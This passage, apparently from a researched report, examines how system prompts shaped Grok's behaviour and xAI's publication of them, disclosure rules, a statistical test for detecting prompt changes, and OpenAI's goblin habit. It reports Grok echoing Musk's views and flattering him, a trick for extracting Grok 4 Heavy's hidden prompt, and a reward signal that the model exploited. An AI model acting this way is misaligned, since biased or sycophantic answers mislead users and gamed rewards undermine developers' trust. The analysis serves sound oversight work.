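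These sentences address the two chains at different points. The identity line stops Grok from searching, so it doesn't find the meme. The line about independent analysis lets Grok search but instructs it not to adopt what it finds. This second line doesn't remove the knowledge that produced the behaviour, because the prompt's description of the model still starts with "built by xAI", and Grok learned the connection between xAI and Musk in training.

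The identity line also covers more than the problem it was meant to fix. A question about whether Grok had praised Hitler the week before would be about its behaviour, so Grok would be under instruction to distrust news reports on the subject and not to search for them, even though its training data would hardly include events that recent. Nobody has published a test of how Grok answered such questions, but the fix for a wrong surname could plausibly have made it less accurate about its own record.

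xAI then patched the prompt further. The version of Grok 4's prompt that Kröger and Barkett used in their experiments includes an instruction to reject any vulgar or inappropriate past Grok replies that turn up in search results. Like the outsider's copy, it also allows Grok to ignore a user's attempt to force a particular format or a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Willison's request for a one-word answer fits that description well. xAI published no count of how often Grok looked up Musk before or after any of these changes.

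### The permission that came back

While xAI was adding these lines, Grok 4's prompt still allowed it to make "politically incorrect" claims. Many reporters had blamed that permission for the posts of 8 July. Willison was surprised to find the permission in Grok 4's prompt, because xAI had just removed it from Grok 3's.

| Date in 2025 | Prompt | The "politically incorrect" line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Grok on X | xAI adds it |
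| 8 July | Grok on X | xAI removes it |
| 11 July | Grok 4, as recited to Willison | Present, for claims that are "well substantiated" |
| 13 July, by file name only | Grok 4, outsider's copy | Present, and now requires "empirical evidence" |
| 15 July | Grok 4, as xAI published it | Present, according to MediaPost |

Field wrote on 15 July that xAI had "briefly removed" the line and then restored it, but there is no sign that xAI removed it for Grok 4. The Decoder, describing the Times's study, reports that xAI restored the permission only on 15 July. The dates are compatible if the Times was following the prompt of the Grok account on X while Willison was reading the private chatbot's. This is likely, because xAI kept separate files for different versions, but none of the reports confirms it.

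The line was in Grok 4's prompt for at least several days, at first in its original loose wording, but Grok 4 did not repeat the outburst of 8 July. The surname answers don't count as a repeat because they came from search results. The line was therefore not sufficient to cause the 8 July posts, as was already likely from the 31 hours before the code update.

That leaves open whether the permission contributed, because Grok 4 was a new model and people mostly used it in private conversations, away from the hostile threads on X. If The Decoder's date of 15 July refers to the X account, the following weeks are a better test, because Grok was replying in hostile threads with the permission restored but without the three lines that xAI blamed. Grok did not resume praising Hitler on that scale, although The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* noted in November that it still sometimes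 produced Holocaust denial.

### The New York Times's replay

The line did apparently have a less dramatic effect. The New York Times used Grok's API, the interface that lets outside programs use the model, to ask it 41 political questions written by NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, the reporters asked the questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The radio programme Here & Now (2025) says that the study covered thousands of answers, which implies many for each question.

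The main result, quoted by the statistics and graphics site FlowingData, is that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. There were 41 questions, so at least 21 answers moved right, about 14 moved left and at most about six did not move. The Decoder reported that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which describes where the answers stood rather than which way they had moved.

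One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which contained the new permission, it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents". This was the answer Musk had wanted in June, but it was wrong. NPR notes that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and more deadly since at least 2001.

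Grok's political leaning shifted in both directions between May and July. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed this within days. In an example from The Decoder, Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that science recognised two.

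The sharp move to the left is close to an ablation, since the known change to the public prompt on 8 July was the removal of the permission. If xAI changed nothing else in that update, removing this one sentence shifted a whole set of political answers, even though the sentence alone had not been enough to produce praise for Hitler. The return to the right by 11 July needs a different explanation, because by The Decoder's dating the permission was still absent. The new prompt told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Two different sentences may have had a similar effect, perhaps because both resemble things that people on the right often say about the press and polite opinion.

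None of the lines quoted in these reports mentions taxes, abortion or gender, so the model had to infer a position on each. That may be why the results shifted in both political directions. A content rule would have worked better for a developer who wanted conservative answers on abortion. It would also have been easier to write, though much harder to defend in public.

The third that moved left also suggests that training limits what such lines can do. The Washington Post later tested a newer model, Grok 4.3, and found that it gave more right-leaning answers than any of its competitors, The Decoder reports, but still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder attributes the left lean to Grok having learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output. The Post's result fits the Times's, though the Post tested a finished product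 and did not separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

### What a replay controls for

Screenshots of Grok from May and July may differ in the model, the question and the surrounding posts as well as the prompt. The Times's replay varied only the prompt, so consistent differences between the answers come from the prompt's wording. The study is therefore better evidence of the effect of wording than anything xAI published about Grok, although it concerns political slant and not the failures that made the news.

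The Times also tested what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without xAI's editorial instructions. This version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant resulted from deliberate choices. The comparison supports the claim that the prompt caused much of the slant, but it doesn't show that xAI intended each effect. xAI is very unlikely to have intended the leftward movement on abortion.

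Testers can replay only the prompts they have. Willison noted that xAI updated its public prompt files by hand, and a replay of the public text for the night of 7 July would have left out the retired instructions that xAI considered decisive.

It also leaves out changes to the model. Users who noticed a difference between 6 and 11 July were comparing two prompts and, in many cases, two models, because xAI released Grok 4 between those dates. A test that uses one model for every prompt will pair some prompts with a model that xAI did not write them for. The example about political violence may reflect this omission. The prompt of 16 May produced a refusal in the replay, but in June the deployed Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly". The question or the prompt may have been slightly different by then, but the model or the material in its context may also have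 changed.

The third gap is search results, which matter most for Grok 4's two failures. Without web access, Grok could not have found the meme or Musk's posts, so a replay of the July prompt would have produced neither failure. If the replay had included web access, Grok would have searched a web that now contained articles about both failures.

Some of the political change may also have come from Grok looking up Musk's opinions. Here & Now recounts that Grok once named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his. xAI may have edited the prompt overnight, but Grok could have given the same answer by looking up Musk's views, without any line about birth rates in its prompt. heise mentions other cases in which Grok seemed to adopt Musk's wording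 soon after he had promised a fix.

### Praise for Musk in November 2025

Four months later, the Grok account on X began posting extravagant praise of Musk, including claims that he was fitter than LeBron James, would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match and was the greatest person in modern history. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that many of these posts soon disappeared. Musk wrote that users had manipulated Grok, but Engadget pointed out that their questions looked straightforward.

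xAI had released Grok 4.1 a few days before the change, and The Verge found that it had also updated the public prompt three days before. The new text banned "snarky one-liners" and answers based on beliefs expressed by Musk, by xAI or in Grok's own earlier posts. Nothing in these instructions clearly explained the praise. When The Verge asked the private chatbot to compare Musk and James, it said James had the better physique, so the cause may have been something specific to X, such as an unpublished instruction, a different version of the model or the posts Grok was reading there.

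The case therefore can't be attributed to a line in the prompt, but it does show a limit of xAI's fix for the opinion searches. A rule against borrowing Musk's beliefs doesn't cover whether Musk is a better athlete than LeBron James.

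## xAI's publication of its prompts and what outsiders could check

xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, which allowed The New York Times to replay old prompts and The Verge to look for an explanation of Grok's praise for Musk. Most outside analysis of Grok since then has depended on those files. But during the worst failure, in July, Grok received instructions that the files did not contain, and by 2026 xAI had apparently stopped updating them.

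### What xAI released

After the South Africa posts, xAI put the prompts on GitHub and said it would continue publishing them there, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The repository, called grok-prompts, is a project folder with a dated record of every edit. The *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, lists files for the main chat assistant, the Grok account on X, the "Grok Explain" button on X and the summaries written by the research feature DeepSearch. xAI later added prompts for Grok 4. The licence lets anyone reuse the text, provided they release modified versions on the same terms.

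The files are prompt templates written in Jinja, a format that allows slots and conditions. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, reproduces the start of the Grok 3 file. A line telling Grok that it can search the web appears only if the setting "disable_search" is off, and lines about remembering earlier conversations appear only if "enable_memory" is on. These two settings alone can produce four different prompts from one file.

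The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in July 2025 that Anthropic had released the full prompt for Claude 3 in March 2024 and had regularly published the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024. Neowin, a technology news site, was therefore wrong to report that xAI was the first frontier AI company to make such prompts public.

xAI's format did have an advantage, because GitHub shows exactly which words changed and when. Anthropic lists its prompts on one long web page. To compare two versions in April 2026, Simon Willison had Claude split that page into separate files and give them made-up edit dates, so that GitHub would display the differences, as he describes in Willison (2026), *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. GitHub also lets the public respond. In autumn 2025, xAI's page showed 46 open comments or complaints about the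 prompts and 25 suggested edits.

### What readers learned from the files

The edit record let journalists date changes precisely. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* dated the new lines to the minute on Sunday 6 July, whereas Fortune, relying on Lucas Hansen, dated the same change to Monday. A one-day error matters because the antisemitic posts came in two waves only a few days apart. Hansen could also compare the new text with the May version and see that the instructions to distrust the media had become stronger.

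Outsiders also noticed when xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, pointed out the deletion on the evening of 8 July, according to Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. xAI had not yet explained anything, so the deletion was the first sign of what it was doing about the posts.

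The files were useful again in January 2026, when Grok was under criticism for making sexualised images of minors. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that the public safety rules banned such material and gave the ban the highest priority. But the same rules included an instruction to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The published rules were two months old, so they didn't include any fix xAI had made since. Nobody has published a test of Grok with the good-intent line removed, and the line's effect is unknown. But because xAI had published the rules, outsiders could read the line and object to it.

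The AI Futures Project expects publication to prevent some bad edits, because a company won't add a line that it would be embarrassed to see quoted. Its essay mentions Google's image generator, which in 2024 drew Vikings and Nazi soldiers as black or brown. It attributes this to a line telling the model to specify different genders and ethnicities "for each depiction including people". Like the instruction that xAI's critics suspected in May, the line was not limited to cases where it made sense. A reader could easily have asked how it would affect historical pictures. Google's own staff could have asked too, but evidently they either did not or were not heard.

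### Where the public text and the live prompt differed

If xAI's account of the July failure is right, the incomplete prompt files it had published misled readers about the cause. On 10 July, Willison wrote that his "best guess" at the root of the problem was the pair of lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims. Reichlin-Melnick had also suspected the public prompt. On 12 July, xAI blamed other lines, including the one that Willison could not find in the published history.

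Willison called xAI's manual updates "clearly not adequate for the job" and recommended software that would publish each new prompt as it went live. This would have prevented ordinary delays, but it might not have revealed the July lines, because other software added them and they could have been missing even from an up-to-date copy of the templates. To reveal them, xAI would have had to publish the final text that the model received, with users' private data removed.

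Outsiders could not establish whether xAI was hiding Grok 4 Heavy's system prompt. After Heavy refused to show the prompt, a user asked whether this was because it contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Heavy answered "Yes." The answer is weak evidence because the user had supplied the explanation and the model only had to agree.

The possible display bug involved formatting tags in the prompt, which the website apparently failed to show. Another user got around it by asking Heavy to replace the angle brackets in the tags with underscores. The recovered text doesn't quite fit Willison's other suggestion, that Heavy had found the regular Grok 4 prompt on the web. It begins by calling Grok "a curious AI", whereas the published Grok 4 prompt begins "You are Grok 4 built by xAI". If Heavy copied its answer from the web, it probably copied a different version.

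Some of xAI's most extreme persona instructions became public only by accident. 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed the prompts for its companions, characters that users can choose to talk to. In one prompt, the character description begins "You are a crazy conspiracist" and adds that the character spends a lot of time on 4chan, a forum known for extreme content. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 list of the repository's contents included no companion prompts. The list may be incomplete, but if it is right, xAI had left out the prompts most useful for studying the effects of persona instructions.

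Even a complete and current set of prompts would leave out anything a company had trained into the model. The AI Futures Project concedes that a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion could avoid any rule about prompts by using fine-tuning instead. It therefore wants companies to publish their model specs too, the documents that set out how a model should behave and guide its training. It accepts that companies could black out dangerous passages, such as a list of bomb-making techniques, if they explained each omission.

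To stop companies from publishing one prompt and using another, the essay relies on existing laws against corporate deception, backed by protection for whistleblowers. These would deter deliberate deception but would do less about the discrepancy of July 2025, which by xAI's account was a software fault that nobody at the company had noticed.

### An archive without recent entries

xAI kept the repository going for about seven months. It made a change on 2 September 2025, another in November when it released Grok 4.1, and the last one on record that December. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, gives December as the latest update. SourcePulse's page agrees, since at the end of May it put the last edit six months earlier. The same page also describes the repository as "actively updated", presumably because nobody had revised the description.

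xAI is very unlikely to have left Grok's live prompts unchanged for half a year, since it had edited them several times within ten days in July 2025. It also released new models. *System Prompts Leaks*, an online collection of extracted prompts, includes one for Grok 4.2 with several personalities. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026, and Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* notes that it was the second release in a row without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests and limits. xAI may have resumed updating the repository after June, but there is no report of it.

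This explains why two well-informed sources appear to contradict each other. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI with "regularly" releasing its prompts, directly above the December date. The old files were still online and useful for rerunning Grok's 2025 prompts, but Willison's description was the accurate one for anyone who wanted Grok's current instructions.

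### What other companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute has compared companies' disclosure three times, covering seven companies in July 2025, eight that November and nine in July 2026. Each time, only Anthropic and xAI had published the prompts of their chat products. The 2026 comparison also records which companies publish a detailed account of how they want their models to behave, and which have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

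| Company | Chat product's system prompt | Detailed account of intended behaviour | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Published | Signed |
| OpenAI | Not published | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | Not published | Signed |
| Mistral | Not published | Not published | Signed |
| xAI | Published, last updated December 2025 | Not published | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
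| Meta | Not published | Promised | Declined to sign |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Not published | Not published | No public position |

Anthropic's archive grew from six models in July 2025 to 13 a year later, with a count of the updates to each model's prompt. It has two long-standing gaps: it doesn't describe the tools available to Claude, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic's API.

Companies that don't publish their chat prompts differ in what else they make available. DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai had released the weights of leading models by July 2025, so anyone running those models could write their own prompt, but the companies kept the prompts of their own chat services private. OpenAI and Mistral publish the instructions for their coding tools, Codex and Vibe. After extracting the study-mode prompt in July 2025, Willison thought that OpenAI mostly no longer tried to stop ChatGPT from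 reciting its prompts.

xAI's repository included the text that it put ahead of developers' messages to Grok. OpenAI was less open about such text. In August 2025, a user extracted what appeared to be the hidden prompt that Willison had noticed in GPT-5's API. It included a tone instruction that set the model's "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison thought the extract was probably accurate because a similar prompt had leaked before, but he could not confirm it. A developer who found GPT-5 too curt would not have known about this instruction.

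### What the rules require

Measure 7.1 of the EU code of practice is the nearest thing to a disclosure rule. Signatories agree to describe how they intend a model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. They also agree to provide the system prompt. The code is not legally binding, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

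The measure is in the safety and security chapter, so it covers xAI as well as the companies that signed the whole code. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore agreed to include system prompts they do not publish in reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Futures Project had hoped that a rule in any large market would make prompts public everywhere, but this measure does not require companies to publish them. A report on a model is also a poor way to track changes to its prompt, which the company may edit overnight.

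A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It mentions disclosing the system prompt as one way for a vendor to be open about any ideological judgments. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), and the Department of Energy (2026) followed in May 2026 with a letter on its own purchasing.

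According to Executive Gov, a news site about government contracting, agencies must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for users to send feedback. The list does not include the system prompt. Agencies may ask for more, but the memo tells them to avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data, and a vendor could argue that its prompt is sensitive too. Whatever a vendor hands over goes to the agency buying the product, and the rules do not cover the version of Grok that replies to the public on X.

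California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but these don't include a chatbot praising Hitler for 16 hours because of its prompt. The Future of Life Institute summarises the reportable incidents as four kinds of event: deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control, and a model deceiving its developers in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

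### Detecting a change from the answers alone

An outsider who can't see the prompt can still look for changes with the statistical test that Kröger and Barkett used. They adapted it from a method called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues had designed to find out whether someone was using another company's prompt without permission. It needs only the ability to ask questions, and in detail it works as follows:

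1. The tester writes a few open questions on a sensitive topic. Kröger and Barkett used five for each experiment, which GPT-4o wrote for them. One asked how governments should balance individual freedom with collective safety in a crisis.
2. The tester asks each question many times and saves the answers as the first batch. Later, the tester asks the same questions the same number of times to get a second batch.
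3. A separate program turns each answer into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester averages each batch. This gives two lists, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂.
4. The tester computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, *s* = (*μ*₁ · *μ*₂) / (|*μ*₁| |*μ*₂|). It equals 1 if they point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.
5. For each question, the tester mixes the answers from both batches, deals them at random into two new batches of the original size and computes the similarity again. The tester repeats this many times.
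6. The share of shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower, is the *p*-value. If it is below 0.05, the tester concludes that the prompts were different.

The shuffling shows how much two batches differ by chance. If nothing has changed, the real batches should look like any random division of the same answers. If the prompt has changed, the real batches contain different kinds of answer, but each shuffled batch mixes both kinds, so the shuffled averages are closer together than the real ones. Shuffling within each question keeps the number of answers per question equal, so a difference between questions can't look like a change over time.

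Suppose a tester collects 20 answers to each of five questions in June and again in July, and the two averages have a similarity of 0.95. The tester shuffles the answers 1,000 times, and only three shuffles produce a similarity of 0.95 or less. The *p*-value is 0.003, so the tester reports a change. If 400 shuffles had produced a similarity that low, the *p*-value would be 0.4, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

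A test like this can pick up changes that users would miss. Kröger and Barkett give two answers by the same model to a question about abortion policy. With a neutral prompt, the model lists points of agreement and the main disputes. With a prompt describing it as a member of a conservative Christian community who never mentions their faith, it recommends support for mothers and a culture that values every human life. Someone who saw only the second answer might find it reasonable and not realize that a persona instruction had produced it.

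For a realistic test, Kröger and Barkett took Grok 4's prompt from xAI's repository and rewrote it by hand to favour a conservative Christian worldview. They had no real biased prompt to use, since xAI never released the edit of 14 May. They then compared 50 pairs of batches. The test detected all 37 pairs in which the prompts differed and raised no false alarm on the 13 in which both batches came from the same prompt.

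The 37 detections all concern the same rewrite, so they show that the test reliably detects that edit. It was a large edit, which added a line about traditional values and Judeo-Christian ethics and changed the slant of four other lines. The single permission that xAI added on 6 July was a much smaller change. In their other experiments, Kröger and Barkett added just a sentence or two, and the test nearly always detected the addition, but the original prompts were only one sentence long. They did not try a small edit to a long prompt, which is what an auditor of Grok would most often need to detect.

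The 13 controls are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. At a threshold of 0.05, the test should wrongly detect a change in about 1 of 20 comparisons, so there is a 51% chance of no false alarms in 13 (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Someone who ran the test every week for a year on an unchanged chatbot would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge the problem of repeated testing. A stricter threshold would reduce it but make small changes harder to detect.

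Whether the method would have caught Grok's real failures depends on the questions asked. It would have flagged the South Africa edit at once, but X users noticed that one just as quickly. It would probably have missed the February line, which affected only search results about Musk, Trump and misinformation, unless the tester had asked about exactly that. Five polite questions in a private chat would not have revealed the effects of the July lines, which caused harm in hostile threads on X.

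A positive result could come from an edited prompt, a new model or, if the chatbot searches the web, a change in the news. The test does not show which of these was the cause or which way the answers moved. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the answers with the positions of political parties, which is closer to what The New York Times did with its replay. But they think existing methods for this may cost too much to run often.

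Testers could also use the method to check the public files, which is close to what Levin and colleagues designed it for. They could give the published prompt to Grok through the API, put the same questions to the live chatbot, and test whether the answers differ. A clear difference would suggest that the public copy was out of date or incomplete. Testers would need the same model, template settings and search access, and would have to allow for the text that xAI adds to API requests. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Grok, though a daily comparison might have shown on 8 July that the bot was not using the prompt on GitHub.

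## ChatGPT's Nerdy personality and the spread of goblins, 2025 to 2026

In late April 2026, people reading a prompt that OpenAI had put on GitHub found a line forbidding its coding agent, Codex, to talk about goblins. OpenAI soon published an explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces the habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose, and the training that went with it. The mentions were harmless, but OpenAI counted them and published some of the results, which neither Microsoft nor xAI had done for their chatbots' failures. The case also ended differently, because OpenAI's next model still talked about goblins after the company withdrew the persona instruction.

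### The prompt and the first counts

When a user chose Nerdy, ChatGPT added a system prompt to the start of their conversations. The prompt began with a persona instruction, telling the model that it was an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Tone instructions then told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and treat the world's strangeness as something to enjoy. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention goblins or any other creature.

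OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's mentions of goblins in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to include both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

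These figures show how much the word's use grew, but not how common it was. A 175% rise means that the word appeared 2.75 times as often, which is still rare if it was rare before. OpenAI was not alarmed by the rise. The timing of the figures also does not establish what caused it.

The habit was probably older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a blog about language, reports mentions of goblins and gremlins in the blogger's chats from the time of GPT-4o. The blogger had assumed that OpenAI intended them to imitate the humour on Tumblr, where users often call themselves goblins. OpenAI also says the pattern may have begun earlier. An early start fits its explanation, since training can only reward a word that the model already uses sometimes.

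By March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, the chatbot's references to goblins were hard for users to miss. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 complained of three mentions of goblins in four messages, including the warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI also noticed the increase and began a second investigation.

### Where the goblins were

This time OpenAI sorted ChatGPT's answers by personality. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how far apart the groups were:

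- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342
- Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI argued that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT's responses.

The ratio alone doesn't prove that the prompt was responsible, because users chose the personality themselves, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games, where goblins are common. But their interests are unlikely to have changed much in three months, while the number of goblin mentions changed noticeably. OpenAI published a chart comparing GPT-5.2, which ChatGPT used in December, with GPT-5.4. The percentages below come from reports of that chart in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*.

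| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Slight fall | Just under 1 |

The chart and the ratio together allow a rough estimate of how much the Nerdy prompt mattered under GPT-5.2. If the ratio of 78 describes GPT-5.4, and the default personality's growth stands for everything outside Nerdy, then the ratio grew by a factor of 39.8 / 1.64, or about 24, between the two models. Dividing 78 by 24 gives a ratio of about 3 under GPT-5.2. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because Quirky, Cynical and Friendly grew faster than the default.

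OpenAI mentions no change to the prompt's wording during those months. If the wording stayed the same, its effect grew from mild to enormous because the underlying model had changed. Testing the Nerdy prompt on GPT-5.2 would have revealed little about what it would do in GPT-5.4.

### What the training rewarded

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its models to follow the personality prompts. In this method, the model writes many answers to the same task, a reward signal scores each answer, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One reward signal scored how well answers suited the Nerdy personality.

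To find the source of the goblins, OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out at once because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creatures had an advantage, and the advantage in each may have been tiny. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of creatures. If the datasets were independent, a reward with no bias towards creatures would favour them in at least 16 of 21 by chance about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, that probability would be smaller still. But Codex was looking through several reward signals for one that stood out, which raises the probability of a chance result above these estimates.

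The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word "goblin" from that of the style around it. An answer that calls a tax rule a little goblin is probably playful in other ways, and those may have raised its score. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The distinction made little difference to what the model learned, since the training reinforced the whole answer, including the word "goblin".

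Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that a company may have a rich idea of what "nerdy" means while the model pursues it "in a very narrow way". Mentioning creatures was an easy way to sound playful in an answer about anything. Before OpenAI gave its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander had similarly guessed that a few human raters liked goblins and the training exaggerated their taste. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or software produced the Nerdy scores.

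### How the habit spread beyond the prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread beyond that prompt, it tracked how often answers mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

To use invented numbers, training might raise the rate from 10 to 40 goblin mentions per 1,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 1 to 4 without it. A goblin would still be ten times as likely with the prompt, but both rates would have quadrupled, even though training rewarded goblins only when the prompt was present. This is probably because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training under one prompt can change its answers under all of them.

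The released models don't fit this pattern. According to the chart, goblins became about 40 times as common under Nerdy but only 1.6 times as common under the default personality. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its training measurements may cover only part of the process, and later stages may have suppressed goblins more in ordinary answers than in nerdy ones. The chart also suggests that the habit spread most to personalities that resemble Nerdy. Quirky had the next-largest increase, while Efficient and Professional, which leave little room for jokes, had none.

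OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a goblin.
3. The model therefore produces more goblins in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them.
5. The model becomes more likely to write about goblins, including in the next batch of answers.

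Step 4 matters most for the spread. Reinforcement learning had connected goblins with the Nerdy prompt, at least loosely. If an answer that mentions goblins becomes a fine-tuning example without that prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5. It also found suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

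OpenAI says its evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The caution is justified, because another reward that favoured creatures would also have raised both rates. Retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but that is expensive at this scale, and OpenAI doesn't report having done it.

The goblin case prompted an experiment on small open models, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They collected thousands of answers to everyday questions, and every answer mentioned a goblin. One answer to a question about the time in Perth quotes the "ancient wisdom of the goblins". They trained some models to imitate these answers with a persona prompt, some with no system prompt, and some first with no system prompt and then with a persona prompt. Afterwards, they counted how many of the models' answers to new questions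 mentioned a goblin. The results below are averages over three persona prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only with a persona prompt produced a habit that almost never appeared under other prompts. Using the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt gave much the same result, with the habit's rate 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. But when the model already had a goblin habit in its ordinary character, the same persona training raised the habit's rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

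This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but adds a condition. Rewarding mentions of goblins under one prompt does not necessarily spread them to others, but ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins in ordinary conversations since at least GPT-5.1, so the Nerdy training had an existing habit to strengthen. The experiment is only a rough model of what happened at OpenAI. It used imitation instead of rewards, and every example contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only favoured them. Zhao and colleagues use the results in a broader theory of when training under one prompt affects behaviour under others.

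### Why retiring Nerdy did not cure GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers dropped sharply. Based on the earlier figures, if all of Nerdy's users had moved to personalities with the average rate of the rest, the total would have fallen to about 34% of its previous level (33.3 / 0.975). Deleting the prompt was therefore a good remedy for most of the goblin mentions in that model, but it could not affect the third that came from conversations without the prompt.

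GPT-5.5, released in April, never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy was removed. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of creatures. Those examples passed the habit from one model to the next without the Nerdy prompt.

The Nerdy prompt is therefore responsible for the goblins in a different sense from the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. While the prompt was in use, it produced a playful character that was fond of goblins, and deleting it ended that effect. But the prompt had also defined the style that the reward was supposed to encourage during training, and that training changed the model's weights, which editing a prompt can't undo.

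It is uncertain how much the prompt's wording contributed to the problem. A prompt asking for playful language gives a model no particular reason to choose goblins over puns. The same prompt might have caused no trouble with a better reward, and a differently worded nerdy prompt with the same reward might also have led to responses full of goblins. OpenAI tested neither possibility, but its audit identified the reward as the central cause and did not show that any particular phrase in the prompt was at fault.

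Northeastern Global News compares the goblins with Grok's fixation on South Africa in May 2025. In both cases, users saw the chatbot bring up a subject they hadn't asked about. Grok's problem began with an edit to its prompt and largely stopped when xAI reversed the edit, whereas ChatGPT needed new training. Nobody could have identified this difference from screenshots alone.

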